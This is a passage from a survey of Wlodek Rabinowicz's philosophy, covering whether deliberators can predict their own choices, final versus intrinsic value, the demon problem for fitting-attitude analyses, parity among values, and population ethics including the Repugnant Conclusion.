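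Rabinowicz then repaired the argument for him. Suppose Anna only thinks it likely that she would go to the cinema if she took the second bet. She thinks it unlikely that she will go until someone offers her the bet, and then she thinks it likely. Her probability for going therefore depends on whether the bet is on offer, which a betting rate can't do. But the same reasoning applies to her choices next month, which she surely can predict. To avoid this, one could suppose that she forgets each bet as soon as she has made it, so that it can't affect what she does next month. She has no time to forget if she bets and chooses at the same moment, so the repaired argument can be limited to present choices.

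Levi's argument starts from a bet on the better option. Suppose someone offers Anna a bet that costs 100 and pays 100 if she goes to the concert. She now has four options.

| | Concert | Cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the bet | 15 | −90 |
| Refuses the bet | 15 | 10 |

Taking the bet and going to the concert is as good as anything else Anna can do. She should therefore be willing to pay the full 100, which makes her betting rate for the concert 1 and her probability for the cinema 0. But Levi also held that an action one is certain not to perform is not an option. Then Anna's only options are rational ones, and the rules of rational choice never exclude anything. To avoid this, Levi concluded that she has no probabilities for her options.

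Rabinowicz objected that being willing to do two things together does not mean being willing to do one of them by itself. A motorist behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but should not accelerate unless sure of changing lanes. Likewise, if Anna has any doubt that she will go to the concert, she would be foolish to pay 100 for a bet that can't make her a profit.

In 2007 Levi replied that such doubts cannot arise, because taking the bet and going to the concert is a single option, which Anna can choose. If she has to consider the bet by itself, she is no longer deciding where to go, and nobody denies that she can then have a probability for where she will go.

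Rabinowicz had foreseen this reply and mostly accepted it. He agreed that people have no betting rates for the options they are choosing between, but he concluded that some probabilities are not betting rates, rather than that the probabilities don't exist. Levi wrote that he had always meant his argument to depend on equating probabilities with betting rates. So they agreed that the strong thesis follows if probabilities are betting rates, but disagreed about whether a probability that is not a betting rate is worth having.

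Rabinowicz did try to save some connection between these probabilities and betting. Suppose Anna can commit herself to either buying or selling a bet on A, at price $C$ and prize $S$, with the other party deciding which. Buying is worth $P(A)S-C$ to her and selling is worth $C-P(A)S$. One of these is negative unless both are zero. If she has no idea which side she will get, and judges the offer by its worst expected value, she accepts exactly when $P(A)=C/S$. The commitment gives her no extra reason to do A or to avoid it, so her probability for A doesn't change. Rabinowicz admitted that people are rarely completely uncertain in this way, and that she should refuse under Levi's own rule for choosing under uncertainty.

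### Whether such probabilities have a use

Spohn had a simpler argument, which he thought explained the strong thesis's appeal. He argued that people choose the action they like best, however probable it is. Since the probabilities of actions make no difference to the choice, there is no reason to suppose that anyone has them. Levi agreed, and called them "a useless epiphenomenon".

Rabinowicz gave three answers. First, Anna may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, and she still has it. She has no reason to give up the resulting probability unless it does some harm. Second, the probability can save her effort. If an option looks unattractive and she is unlikely to choose it, she needn't spend much time on it.

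His third answer was that these probabilities explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man believes that Death, who is good at predicting where people go, is waiting for him in one of two towns. As he inclines towards one town, it becomes more probable that he will go there, and so that Death is there. He then inclines towards the other, and the same thing happens.

Spohn replied privately that the second and third answers treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, which it is not. That seems a fair defence of his decision models, which can leave these probabilities out, but it doesn't show that people lack them.

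### When a bet disturbs the belief

Rabinowicz and Lina Eriksson later argued that bets on one's own choices are one case of a much wider problem. Offering a person a bet to measure her degree of belief can change that belief. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (Eriksson and Rabinowicz 2013) sets out the problem in full. For example, Anna is fairly confident that she will fall asleep tonight, but if she bet on it, she might lie awake trying. If a stranger offers her a bet on a horse, she wonders what the stranger knows. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014), a shorter version, notes that Frank Ramsey had already seen the difficulty in 1926. He compared it to measuring an electric field by introducing a charge, which changes the field.

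Roughly, they argue, Anna should accept a bet on A only if

$$\frac{C}{S}\le P(A\text{ would be true if I took the bet}\mid \text{I have the chance to take it}).$$

The right-hand side equals $P(A)$ only if the bet would not affect A and the opportunity to bet is no evidence about A.

Jeffrey had compared bets to thermometers, which are reliable within a certain range. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that no range of propositions is safe, since the person offering a bet may be better informed about any of them. In one of their cases, a bookmaker will not tell Anna whether she is buying or selling a bet until she has agreed to it. She would suspect that he knows more than she does, and refuse even at the rate that matches her probability. Rabinowicz had proposed a very similar arrangement in 2002, which therefore also requires a bookmaker with no inside knowledge.

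They suggest defining beliefs by two roles, tracking the truth and guiding action, though they say this idea needs much more work. Their examples still strengthen the case against Spohn and Levi, because the fact that a bet would keep Anna awake doesn't show that she has no degree of belief about falling asleep tonight.

### The debate since 2007

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gave the same answer to both betting arguments. Hájek also objected that, under the strong thesis, probabilities vanish when someone starts deliberating and reappear when they have decided, although Bayesians hold that probabilities should change only in response to evidence. Rabinowicz had noticed this puzzle too. He thought a defender's best explanation was that the mind has separate parts, and that the part that predicts hides its results from the part that chooses. Hájek added that someone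 weighing two job offers would naturally think they were more likely to accept one of them after the dean raised its salary by $10,000.

Rabinowicz's best point against Levi, which doesn't involve bets, is that a person can be certain of choosing rationally without yet knowing which option is rational. The rules of rational choice are then still useful, because the person is deliberating to find out which option is rational under those rules.

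Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, replied that Hájek had overlooked a real puzzle. A would-be marathon runner has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. The puzzle is how she can sincerely resolve to run if she believes she will probably give up training. Another runner always keeps such resolutions but has a 30% chance of getting a place in the race by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first runner would be mistaken to treat giving up as something that just happens to her, like losing a lottery.

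Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction but does not make it impossible, and she leaves open how to express this in probabilities. She thereby concedes a good deal to Hájek. Whether someone keeps up months of training depends mostly on later choices, which Levi agreed one can predict.

Liu and Price (2019) give a closer defence of the strong thesis in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. They return to Ramsey's theory, which works out people's degrees of belief from their choices among gambles. They compare the gambles to switches that a person can set on or off, in a pattern that reveals what the person believes. If one gamble pays out when Anna accepts another, it only adds a prize for accepting the other, so her choice shows what she wants, not what she expects to do. The strong thesis is therefore true in Ramsey's model, though only for present choices.

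Liu and Price add that the model is easy to extend. If Anna carried a digital assistant that estimated from her past behaviour what she would do, she and the assistant together would have probabilities for her present choice. Liu and Price accept Rabinowicz's conclusion if he means only that such extended models are possible, and they think much of the dispute is about words. James Joyce, an opponent of Levi's, counts an intention as a kind of belief that makes itself true, while Ramsey does not count it as a belief. But both can agree that someone making a decision may set aside the evidence about what they are likely to do.

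This diagnosis fits Joyce better than Rabinowicz, whose disagreement with Liu and Price is about more than words. They say that people who deliberate set that evidence aside entirely, while Rabinowicz thought people could keep it and use it to decide which options deserve attention.

Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a draft paper for the Aristotelian Society, takes up the wider question without discussing Rabinowicz, Spohn, Levi or Hájek. Suppose a friend who knows you well is sure that you will decide to adopt a child, and you believe the friend. You haven't decided yet, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you need not give up the prediction, and may even grow surer of it. Her explanation is that you predict by answering whether you will do something, and decide by answering whether to do it. If this is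 right, even the weak thesis is false.

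## What value is and how values compare

The arguments about money pumps and self-prediction take Anna's preferences as given. In his work on value, Rabinowicz asks which preferences and other attitudes things deserve, and whether being valuable is just deserving such attitudes.

### Valuable for its own sake

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not just as a means to something else. It has intrinsic value, in the sense that goes back to G. E. Moore, if its value depends only on what it is like in itself. Philosophers traditionally treated these as the same. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) argued that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things. One of their examples is a dress that Princess Diana's admirers value because it belonged to her. Napoleon's hat and a wilderness that no human has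 touched are similar cases.

Someone might object that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. They answered that the wish for such a connection may explain why people value the dress without making it a mere means. The wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never go there, so we don't value it as a way of getting close to something untouched.

Christine Korsgaard had already argued that, because our own interests give things their value, final value need not be intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accepted her conclusion but not her argument. Our interests might be what makes a thing's features count, but if those features all belong to the thing itself, its value is still intrinsic. Similarly, whether a chess move is legal depends on the position on the board, even though human convention makes the position matter. The dress is a better example because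 the feature that counts is itself a relation.

Many philosophers would say that the fact that Diana's dress exists is what has value here, not the dress itself. The link with Diana is part of that fact, so the value would be intrinsic after all. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen replied that if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable, not the other way round. It is also unclear which fact would be the good one. Someone can think that nobody should destroy the dress without thinking that the world is better for containing it.

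They traced the wish for a reduction to the assumption that valuing something means preferring or promoting it. We prefer and promote states of affairs, such as eating an apple, rather than apples. But we also cherish, protect and admire objects and people.

*Tropic of Value* (2003) considers whether the value of things such as dresses and people reduces to the value of tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as the whiteness of this dress as opposed to whiteness in general. The paper accepts that tropes can have final value but rejects the reduction. Olson, who defends the reduction in *Revisiting the Tropic of Value* (2003), takes the paper's central objection to be that different evaluative attitudes have different sorts of object. That objection is only as strong as the assumption that we can learn what has value by looking at what our attitudes are properly about.

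### The demon problem

That idea comes from the fitting-attitude analysis, on which to be valuable is to be a fitting object of a favourable attitude. An admirable person, for example, is one whom it is fitting to admire. A thing has final value if it is fitting to favour it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is fitting to favour it for its effects. Franz Brentano proposed the analysis in 1889, A. C. Ewing developed it in the 1940s and T. M. Scanlon revived it in 1998. Its main attraction is that it explains why we should favour valuable things, since on this analysis being valuable just is being something we have reason to favour.

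*The Strike of the Demon* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 2004) examines a problem that Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson had raised. In Roger Crisp's version, a demon will hurt us unless we prefer a saucer of mud. In another, the demon will punish us unless we admire it. We then have an excellent reason to admire the demon, yet it isn't admirable. The reason is of the wrong kind, and a defender of the analysis has to explain why without relying on the notion of value.

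The problem also arises without demons. A hedonist thinks that only pleasure has final value, but may also think that people get more pleasure if they care about friendship and knowledge for their own sake. The hedonist then has reason to favour things that, according to hedonism, have no final value. Hedonism may be false, but an analysis of the word "valuable" shouldn't be enough to refute it.

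Derek Parfit distinguished reasons that come from the object of an attitude from reasons that come from the attitude itself. Our reason to want the mud seems to come from the attitude, since wanting the mud protects us from the demon. But the mud also has the property of being such that wanting it protects us. Even if we exclude such properties as artificial, the problem remains when the demon demands that we admire it, because its determination to punish us is a real property of the demon.

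Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen thought Diana's dress had final value because of its relation to her. They therefore couldn't accept the simpler option of allowing only reasons based on what the object is like in itself.

Parfit and Allan Gibbard held that the threat is a reason only to want to admire the demon, or to try to, and not a reason to admire it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen did not share this intuition, since useful effects can be reasons for actions and they saw no reason to treat attitudes differently. They added that even if Parfit and Gibbard are right, someone still has to explain, without appealing to value, when a consideration supports an attitude and when it supports only wanting to have it. The second reply is better because it doesn't depend on whose intuitions are right.

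Their preferred solution was that a reason of the right kind has two roles. It justifies the attitude, and it is also what the person favours the object for. Courage justifies admiring a brave person, and it is also what we admire the person for. The threat justifies wanting the mud for its own sake, but someone who wanted it that way would want it for its colour or texture, say, and not because of the threat.

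For a long time they thought this was enough. Then Folke Tersman pointed out that the demon could demand to be admired for its determination to punish us if we don't admire it. The threat now has both roles, but the demon is still despicable. Stephen Darwall doubted that anyone could admire a demon for that reason. They weren't sure he was right, and thought the problem would remain as long as the case was conceivable.

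D'Arms suggested a repair. Admiration is by nature concerned with strengths, so a right reason for admiring the demon must justify admiration by being a strength. The threat justifies admiration only because we don't want to be punished. The repair may work for emotions such as admiration and shame, but desire and preference don't seem to have any such special concern. That matters for Rabinowicz because he later based his theory of comparisons on preference.

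Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen concluded that the analysis remains in doubt until someone solves the problem. An editor of *Ethics*, which published the paper, called it "philosophical bait and switch". Brentano and Ewing had written about fitting attitudes, and admiring the demon isn't fitting, however much reason we have to do it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen granted that the editor had a point. But if fittingness is left unexplained, it may be as puzzling as value, and if it means matching the object's value, the analysis is circular. Leaving it unexplained seems the better option, since a single notion would still account for the admirable, the desirable and other kinds of value.

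Orsi and Garcia (2021) raised a different difficulty in *The explanatory objection to the fitting attitude analysis of value*. To explain why it is fitting to admire a painting, we have to mention both the painting's features and what admiration is like, but the features alone seem enough to explain why the painting is valuable. If so, being valuable is not the same as being a fitting object of admiration.

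Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2021), in *Explaining value*, replied that the nature of admiration is also part of the full explanation of the painting's value. It determines what being admirable is, and so helps explain why the painting's features make it admirable, though it doesn't itself make the painting admirable. They treated plain goodness the same way, as being fit to approve of and, where possible, to further for its own sake. Orsi and Garcia (2022), in *The new explanatory objection against the fitting attitude account of value*, answered that this reply exposes the analysis to a new objection of the same type. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's reply is convincing for "admirable", a word that mentions the attitude, but less so for plain goodness, because its link with approval is the point in dispute.

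### When either preference is permissible

Suppose Anna could become a lawyer or a musician, and neither career seems better than the other. A small pay rise would improve the legal career, but it still wouldn't seem better than music. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it the better one. So they are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good.

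Ruth Chang used arguments of this form to conclude that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her examples include Mozart and Michelangelo, compared as artists. In *Value Relations* (2008), Rabinowicz explained parity using the fitting-attitude analysis and Joshua Gert's idea that a preference can be required or merely permissible.

- One thing is better than another if one ought to prefer it.
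- Two things are equally good if one ought to be indifferent between them.
- Two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second.

These rules apply to someone who knows both things well and compares them in a given respect. Suppose only three rankings of Anna's options are permissible, with ties shown on the same line.

| Place | First ranking | Second ranking | Third ranking |
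|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law with a rise | Music with a rise | Law with a rise, music with a rise |
| 2 | Law | Music | Law, music |
| 3 | Music with a rise | Law with a rise | |
| 4 | Music | Law | |

Let $K$ be the set of permissible rankings, and write $x \succ_P y$ for "ranking $P$ puts $x$ above $y$". Then

$$x \text{ is better than } y \iff x \succ_P y \text{ for every } P \text{ in } K.$$

A pay rise improves either career, because all three rankings put the career with the rise above the same career without it. But law with a rise isn't better than music, because the second ranking puts music higher. The first ranking puts law with a rise higher, so the two are on a par.

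Gert had used a simpler method, giving each option a range of permissible strengths of preference and counting one option as better only if its whole range lay above the other's. Rabinowicz showed that this can't represent a case like Anna's. The range for law with a rise would have to lie wholly above the range for law, and the range for music with a rise wholly above the range for music. If law's range reaches at least as high as music's, then law with a rise counts as better than music. If music's range reaches higher, then music with a rise counts as better than law. Neither is true in the example. Whole rankings avoid the problem because they show which preferences can go together.

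A permissible ranking may also contain gaps, where a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. This happens when someone sees strong reasons on both sides and can't weigh them up. Such a person might swap a law career with a pay rise for a music career, then swap music for law without the rise, and end up worse off without having cyclic preferences. If every permissible ranking has a gap between two things, Rabinowicz calls them incomparable. His clearest example is a person and a state of affairs.

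There are thus four possible attitudes to a pair: preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent, and having no attitude. At least one must be permissible, which leaves $2^4-1=15$ possible value relations. In one of them, it is permissible to prefer $x$ or to be indifferent, but not to prefer $y$, so $x$ is at least as good as $y$ without being better or equally good. Some of the fifteen may never occur. For instance, some would be ruled out if indifference were always permissible between things on a par. David Braddon-Mitchell's counterexample was analytic and continental philosophy. One may prefer either, but it seems irrational to be indifferent.

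Chang doesn't accept that comparisons of value are about preferences. She thought parity showed that there must be another attitude besides preference and indifference, whereas Rabinowicz needs only permissible preferences that point in opposite directions. He also criticised a model in which she represented parity by several legitimate ways of evaluating the same things. If Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par, an evaluation that puts Mozart higher is wrong, so it is hard to see how it could be legitimate. Two people can have opposite preferences without either being wrong, which gives his account an advantage. But relying on preferences also means he has to solve the demon problem, since a threat can give us reason to prefer the worse of two things.

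Rabinowicz admitted another weakness in his model. It seems true by definition that if $x$ is better than $y$ and $y$ is better than $z$, then $x$ is better than $z$. In the model, this holds only because permissible preferences never run in a circle, which is less certain. In *Value relations revisited* (2012), he redefined preferring $x$ to $y$ as favouring $x$ to a higher degree, where favouring is an attitude to one thing at a time. Degrees can't run in a circle, so preferences in this sense can't either. The drawback is that Anna's circle of ornament boxes can now be only a circle of dispositions to choose.

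John Broome thinks that vagueness explains cases like the two careers. Suppose Anna's legal salary rises a little at a time, until law is clearly the better career. If the careers are incommensurable over a range of salaries, that range presumably has a vague upper limit. Near that limit, it is false that music is better, and neither true nor false that law is better. Broome argued that law would then be better, which is a contradiction. The limit therefore can't be vague, and since a sharp one is implausible, he concluded that there is no such range.

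Rabinowicz disputed this in *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), which shows how to add vagueness to his model, according to the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers. One way is to leave it vague which rankings are permissible. Suppose only one ranking puts music above law, and it is borderline whether that ranking is permissible. If it is, the careers are on a par, and if it isn't, law is better. Music isn't better in either case. This is the situation near the upper limit, but nothing here makes it true that law is better. The model doesn't prove Broome wrong, but it shows that his principle needs its own argument.

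### Adding people

Many people think that creating a person with a reasonably good life makes the world neither better nor worse. On the usual version of this intuition, adding a person is neutral if their wellbeing falls within a neutral range, from zero up to some positive level.

Neutral can't mean "equally good". Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10. Adding Carla at level 6 is better than adding her at level 5, so the two outcomes can't both be exactly as good as not adding her. They must be incommensurable with it. In neutral-range utilitarianism, one population is better than another if its total is higher whichever level $c$ in the range we subtract from each person's wellbeing:

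$$\sum_{i \in A}(w_i-c) > \sum_{j \in B}(w_j-c)\quad\text{for every } c \text{ in the range}.$$

Broome replies that such neutrality is "greedy", because adding a neutral change to a plainly bad one can produce a result that is not worse. Suppose Bertil loses 3 units of wellbeing and Carla comes into existence at level 5. The total changes by $-3+(5-c)$, which is $+2$ if $c$ is 0 and $-8$ if $c$ is 10. The new world is therefore not worse than the old one, even though Bertil is worse off and adding Carla was supposed to be neutral. Broome prefers a single neutral level, whose exact position is vague. Anyone who accepts parity has to expect some greediness, since Anna could move from law to music and take a small pay cut without ending up with a worse career. But greediness is more troubling in Bertil's case, because the loss and the neutral change affect different people.

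In 2009, Rabinowicz proposed a different reading of the range. The usual reading allows a life in the range to be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. On Rabinowicz's reading, such a life is also neutral for that person, neither better nor worse than never existing. Some neutral lives can still be better than others, because they are incommensurable with non-existence rather than equal to it.

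This assumes that we can compare a person's existence with their never existing. Rabinowicz and Gustaf Arrhenius had defended such comparisons using the fitting-attitude analysis. Roughly, existing is better for Carla if someone who cared about her for her own sake ought to prefer that she exist. It doesn't follow that she would have been worse off if she had never existed, because there would have been no Carla to be worse off.

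The proposal bears on what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Rabinowicz at first thought his reading brought the conclusion back but made it harmless, since a life above the whole neutral range might be fairly good. In *Getting Personal*, a lecture in Berlin, Rabinowicz (2018) called this view a mistake, because even the truly repugnant version can return. He took this to count against neutral-range utilitarianism but not against his reading of the intuition.

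### Almost better

Another argument for the Repugnant Conclusion proceeds in steps. It starts with a fairly large population of people with excellent lives. A population with slightly worse lives but many more people seems better, and repeating the change seems to make things better still. After enough steps, everyone's life is barely worth living. If each population is better than the one before, the last is better than the first.

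Larry Temkin answers that "better" is not transitive, so each step can be an improvement even though the last population is worse than the first. Parfit answered that at least some of the steps aren't improvements, because the populations are only "imprecisely" equal. There must be more than one such step for the last population to be worse than the first. If there were only one, the population just before it would be at least as good as the first, and the last would be at least as good as the one just after it. The step would then make things worse, so the populations on either side of it wouldn't be imprecisely equal.

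Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, developed Parfit's answer by arguing that incommensurability comes in degrees. Einstein and Bach may be incommensurable as geniuses, but it is easier to rank Einstein above Chopin, easier still to rank him above Schumann, and he is plainly above Salieri. When there are finitely many permissible rankings, a simple measure is the proportion of them that rank one thing above the other. If that proportion is just below 1, the first thing is "almost better".

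Unlike "better", "almost better" isn't transitive. To see this on a small scale, take four populations, from $P_1$ with the best lives to $P_4$ with the worst, and three permissible rankings:

$$P_1 \succ P_4 \succ P_3 \succ P_2$$

$$P_2 \succ P_1 \succ P_4 \succ P_3$$

$$P_3 \succ P_2 \succ P_1 \succ P_4$$

Each population is above the one before it in two of the three rankings, but $P_1$ is above $P_4$ in all three. With 101 populations and 100 rankings built in the same way, each population is above the one before it in 99 rankings, but the last is below the first in all 100. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare this to Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes form a cycle although no voter's preferences do. They think the stepwise argument is tempting because we mistake "almost better" for "better".

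Arrhenius and Rabinowicz had earlier proved a result that helps to explain these rankings. Suppose a complete ranking puts some amount of a high good above any amount of a low one, and a series of goods leads from the first to the second. Then some amount of one good in the series ranks above any amount of the next. Anyone who ranks populations completely and rejects the Repugnant Conclusion therefore needs a point at which no number of extra people makes up for a slight loss in quality of life. Any particular point looks arbitrary, but Hájek and Rabinowicz can say that permissible rankings each have such a point and differ on where it is.

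Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* uses parity to block arguments of this kind. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle* (2024), Arrhenius and Stefánsson consider Hájek and Rabinowicz's proposal an advance on Parfit's, but argue that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion this way has serious drawbacks, partly because another stepwise argument leads to the same conclusion from weaker and more plausible assumptions. Even if they are right, "almost better" could still explain why the steps in Parfit's original argument look like improvements.
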